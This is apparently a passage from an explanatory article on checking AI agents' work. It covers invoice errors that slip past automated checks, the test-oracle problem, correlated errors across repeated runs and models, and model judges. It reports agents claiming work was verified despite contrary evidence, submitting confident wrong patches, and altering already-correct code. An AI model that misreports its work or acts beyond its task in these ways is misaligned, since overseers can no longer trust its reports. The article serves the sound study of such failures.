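| Error | Type and range | Consistency | State | Extra query | Sequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong supplier | Passed: the number has the right form | Sometimes caught: the currencies may differ | Sometimes caught: the order may name the right supplier | Passed: the tool returns correct data about the wrong supplier | Passed: the steps are in order |
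| Wrong total | Passed: it is an ordinary amount | Caught: subtotal and tax add up to 1,080.00 | Sometimes caught: less than 1,800.00 may be unpaid on the order | Passed: the tool returns the total the agent stored | Passed: the manager approved 1,800.00 |
| Skipped invoice | Passed: there is no record to test | Sometimes caught: a separate count of the batch may differ | Passed: no call triggers the check | Sometimes caught: the inbox may report one more invoice | Passed: the monitor receives no event |
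| Old payment term | Passed: 30 days is a valid term | Sometimes caught: the invoice may show a due date | Passed: the plan matches the supplier's record | Passed: the tool returns 30 days again | Passed: the payment meets the recorded deadline |
| Invented figures | Passed: they are ordinary amounts | Caught: they don't appear on the page | Sometimes caught: the order may show other figures | Passed: the tool returns what the agent stored | Passed: the agent opened the scan first |
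| Misread request | Passed: every call is valid | Passed: every invoice adds up | Passed: every invoice is approved and unpaid | Passed: the tool correctly lists invoices due in March | Passed: approval came before payment |
| Shared wrong price | Passed: it is an ordinary price | Passed: the invoice adds up | Passed: the invoice matches the order | Passed: every query returns 54.00 | Passed: approval came before payment |
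| Disputed invoice | Passed: the call is valid | Passed: the figures are right | Passed: the status is still "approved" | Passed: the tool has no dispute on record | Passed: approval came before payment |

Even the two errors marked "caught" could pass on another document. A receipt may show only a total, so there is nothing to add up. If text-recognition software misreads that total and the model copies the misread number, the record also matches the software's text.

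### Why these errors pass

Some errors pass because nobody has written the rule that would catch them. If the company records disputes, a precondition could block payment of any disputed invoice, but only if someone thinks to write it. Wang and colleagues found a similar gap in Magentic-One, a system in which one agent directs several others. In 26 of 58 failed runs, the model provider's content filter rejected a request and the run crashed. In 25 of these, the harness then printed a "final answer" that no agent had produced. A rule that the final answer must come from an agent would have exposed these answers.

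In other cases, the system doesn't contain a fact that a rule needs. For example, a supplier's new payment term may appear only in an email, with nobody having entered it in the database. A rule that compares the payment date with the recorded term then enforces the old term.

However, the evidence needed to catch an error is often available but unused. Wang and colleagues studied 95 failed runs and found that 68 contained evidence of the mistake before the run ended. Agents acted on that evidence in only 7 runs. In 19 others, an agent acknowledged the evidence but carried on. For example, a verifier noted that some distances were "simulated" and still reported a list of gyms as verified. A separate instance of Claude annotated each run. People had marked the decisive mistake in 88 runs, and in 59% of these Claude placed the start of the error within one step of it. However, the researchers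 report no human check of Claude's judgements about evidence. Evidence is also easier to recognise once the annotator knows that a run has failed.

Finally, code can't decide some properties even when it has all the recorded data. "The March invoices" can mean either set, and no field records which one the manager meant. Even a complete specification doesn't always solve the problem. A coding agent's specification could be a correct reference program, but no general method can decide whether two programs always behave alike.

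### The oracle problem

In software testing, a test oracle is a procedure that separates correct from incorrect behaviour. *On Testing Non-Testable Programs* (Weyuker, 1982) discusses programs that people write to find an answer they don't already have. People likewise use a model to read invoice totals they don't already know.

Barr, Harman and colleagues (2015), in *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, define two properties of an oracle. Let D(a) mean that the oracle accepts behaviour a, and G(a) that the behaviour really is correct. Then the oracle is

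- sound if D(a) implies G(a), so that it accepts only correct behaviour;
- complete if G(a) implies D(a), so that it accepts all correct behaviour.

An exact check accepts every right answer when its stated assumptions hold (it is complete), but it usually accepts some wrong answers too (it is not sound). The eight errors are wrong answers that pass the check, so D(a) is true and G(a) is false. If a task has only one right answer, a check that is both sound and complete accepts only that answer, so it contains enough information to do the task.

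Barr and colleagues sorted 694 publications from 1978 to 2012 by the source of the test oracle. In 317, the oracle came from a specification, a category that includes assertions and contracts. In 245, testers derived it from other sources, such as documentation, past runs or relations between several outputs. Another 76 relied on signs that almost always indicate a fault, such as a crash, and so can't catch silent errors. Only 56 addressed the lack of an automatic oracle.

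When no automatic oracle is adequate, the last resort is a person who knows what the program is for, but people also make mistakes. Barr and colleagues cite an experiment in which people misclassified half of the incorrect invariants that Daikon had inferred from a set of Java programs.

Another option is a pseudo-oracle, a second program written independently to do the same job. If the two outputs differ, at least one is wrong. For a language model, a second run is a tempting substitute for the second program.

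### Five runs with the same mistake

In *Confident and Wrong*, Mehta (2026) tested how much repeated runs reveal. Four models worked as coding agents on 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bug reports from Python projects. They attempted each task five times, each time starting from a fresh copy of the code. Mehta recorded whether each run submitted a patch (a change to the code) and whether the patch passed the project's tests.

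| Model | Runs that submitted a patch | Runs that solved the task | Tasks with five patches and no solution | Share of failed runs that came from those tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 97% | 65% | 7 | 40% |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 44% | 19 | 68% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70% | 50% | 4 | 16% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 99% | 18% | 33 | 80% |

Mehta calls it a "silent semantic failure" when an agent submits five patches and none works. A company that monitored only whether its agents submitted patches would rank GPT-5 first and Gemini last, although Gemini solved more tasks than GPT-5.

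In one task, the astronomy library Astropy silently converted some of a user's data to another type. The correct patch removed the conversion. Claude kept the conversion and worked on a warning message, taking 30 to 50 steps per run. GPT-5 made the same mistake in about 7 steps. All ten runs submitted a patch, and none solved the task.

Wrong patches for the same task resembled one another. Their textual overlap, on a scale from 0 to 1, averaged between 0.18 and 0.39 depending on the model, compared with 0.01 for patches from different tasks. Mehta concludes that the agents repeated one misreading rather than failing at random. But patches for different tasks are a weak comparison, because they change different code. GPT-5's patches had an average similarity of 0.29 across all tasks and 0.27 on its silent failures. If Mehta used the same measure for both figures, similarity doesn't distinguish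 GPT-5's wrong patches from its right ones.

The test results were also consistent. On most tasks, either all five runs succeeded or none did. Claude solved 27 tasks all five times and silently failed on 7 all five times. GPT-5 silently failed on 19 all five times and solved each of the other 31 at least once. Because only 111 of its runs succeeded, it can't have solved more than 20 tasks all five times. So when its five runs had the same result, that result was a failure about as often as a success.

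Faulty tests that reject correct patches would produce the same pattern and could explain some of the eight tasks that no model solved. The models are also old, and Mehta used only one simple harness.

Mehta looked for warning signs that don't require running the tests. One detector flags a sequence of three commands that repeats at least three times. It flagged every task on which Gemini never submitted a patch, with no false alarms for Claude or GPT-5. But a missing patch is already visible, so the detector mainly saves time. It doesn't flag an agent that quickly submits a wrong patch.

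Short runs were a weak sign of silent failure. The correlation between run length and silent failure was −0.26, so length accounts for about 7% of the variation. Some of that may come from differences between the models, since GPT-5 averaged 10.5 steps and had 19 silent failures, while Gemini averaged 78.5 steps and had 4. Length may therefore be less useful for spotting silent failures among the runs of a single model.

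Changing the prompt hardly helped. When the models had to explain the bug before editing, GPT-5's success rate went from 44.4% to 46.0% and Claude's from 65.2% to 64.8%. When GPT-5 had to write a failing test first, its success rate was 44.0%, although its silent failures fell from 19 tasks to 16. An agent that misunderstands a bug report can explain the wrong bug or write a test for the wrong bug.

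Agents also acted when they should have done nothing. Mehta fixed the bugs in ten tasks before giving agents the original bug reports. Each model still changed the correct code in 60% to 90% of its 50 runs.

### What agreement can and can't show

The error in a numerical answer can be written as e = c + ε, where c is the same every time the model attempts the task and ε varies randomly. Averaging n independent runs divides the variance of ε by n but leaves c unchanged.

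Voting across repeated runs has the same limit. Suppose an agent misreads 5 of 100 invoices the same way every time and makes random slips on 5% of its readings of the other 95. A single run gets about 10 invoices wrong. A majority vote over five runs removes nearly all the slips, but the 5 consistently misread invoices stay wrong no matter how many runs are added. Agreement between runs therefore mainly rules out random slips, though disagreement does prove that at least one run is wrong.

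Using different models helps only if they make different mistakes. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) asked models for rough estimates of quantities. Average errors on each question had a correlation of 0.83 between models, or about 0.65 on measures less sensitive to extreme values. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a legal question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. For 98.4% of questions, at least one of the 15 models was right, but a vote among them was right on only 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

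*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), the largest comparison, examined 71 models' answers to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had picked wrong answers at random. More accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often, even when they came from different companies. The questions tested knowledge and reasoning, so the figures may not apply to misread scans.

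### Would more checks close the gap?

Additional checks can catch some of the eight errors if they use data the agent didn't produce. A supplier's monthly statement can reveal a skipped invoice or one booked under the wrong supplier. The supplier's original quotation, which shows 45.00, can reveal the wrong price even though the order and the invoice agree. Checking the delivery record can prevent payment for goods that never arrived.

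Each new source has gaps and causes false alarms of its own. A delivery record that counts boxes doesn't show whether the goods inside are broken. A statement dated 31 March doesn't include a payment made on 2 April, so its balance can differ from the company's even when both are right. Collecting the data may also cost more than the errors it would catch.

For each of their 95 failed runs, Wang and colleagues had Claude judge which kinds of control could have reached the error, and a run could count under several. Automatic tests and similar oracles could have reached the error in 21% of runs, checks of the agent's beliefs against its environment in 43%, a task contract fixed at the start in 67%, and an independent judge that read the unused evidence in 74%. The researchers didn't rerun the agents with any of these controls, so the figures don't measure how often each would work.

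### What model reviewers add

An independent judge is often another language model. In Advani's test on customer-service runs, the best of five judge models found only 13% of the false successes when allowed to flag 10% of runs, while the simple word-frequency classifier found 72%. In the AppWorld tests, the judges received only the list of calls an agent had made. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.37, worse than the 0.5 expected from guessing. Its score fell to 0.27 when it was given a checklist explaining that read-only calls can't complete a task that requires changes.

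Such results arise partly because a recorded run may not contain the evidence a judge needs, such as what a program did to a file. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) therefore argues for judges that can gather evidence themselves. *OpenComputer* (2026) compared a model judge, which read the recorded run, with code that inspected the application's final state. Using the same checklist on 120 tasks, the code agreed with human reviewers on 113 and the model judge agreed with them on 95.

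A model reviewer with access to the system can test conditions that nobody wrote down in advance. For example, it could notice a 14-day term in an email and compare it with the supplier's record. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) instructs its judges to rerun tests, inspect files and ignore claims that an expert has approved the work. In *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (2026), models propose checks and review the evidence, but ordinary code decides whether the work passes. If a check can't run, the result is "not verified". This design prevents a model from approving work because the agent sounds confident, but the models can still fail to propose a check for a requirement.

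A reviewer may also share the agent's mistakes. Kim and colleagues used some models' answers to grade others. They found that the graders overrated weaker models because they accepted wrong answers that matched their own. The overrating was often worse when both models came from the same company.

Evidence from newer models is more encouraging. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) compared Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 as judges of whether agents' work met written criteria. On average, their errors overlapped by only 16.1% on research tasks and 20.6% on coding tasks, so a second reviewer could catch many of the first one's mistakes. But the overlap may exceed chance. Two reviewers who each erred independently on 10% of cases would share only about 5% of their combined errors.

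These reviewers also misjudged what the criteria required. Some accepted work that met only part of a requirement, and others added requirements of their own. GPT-5.4 often treated optional conditions in coding tasks as mandatory. Such mistakes could lead a reviewer to reject correct work as well as miss errors.

### When only the requester knows

A reviewer that receives the instruction "pay the March invoices" reads the same ambiguous words as the agent. It may notice that they have two meanings, but it can't tell from the invoices which one the manager intended, so someone has to ask. The scoring rules in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* reward asking: an agent that asks for missing information succeeds, while one that makes an assumption fails if the result isn't what the user wanted.

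The question has to state how the agent understood the request. A manager will say yes to "Shall I pay the March invoices?" whichever meaning they intended. But if the agent asks "Shall I pay these 11 invoices due in March, including four dated in February?", the manager can correct the misunderstanding before the agent pays anything.
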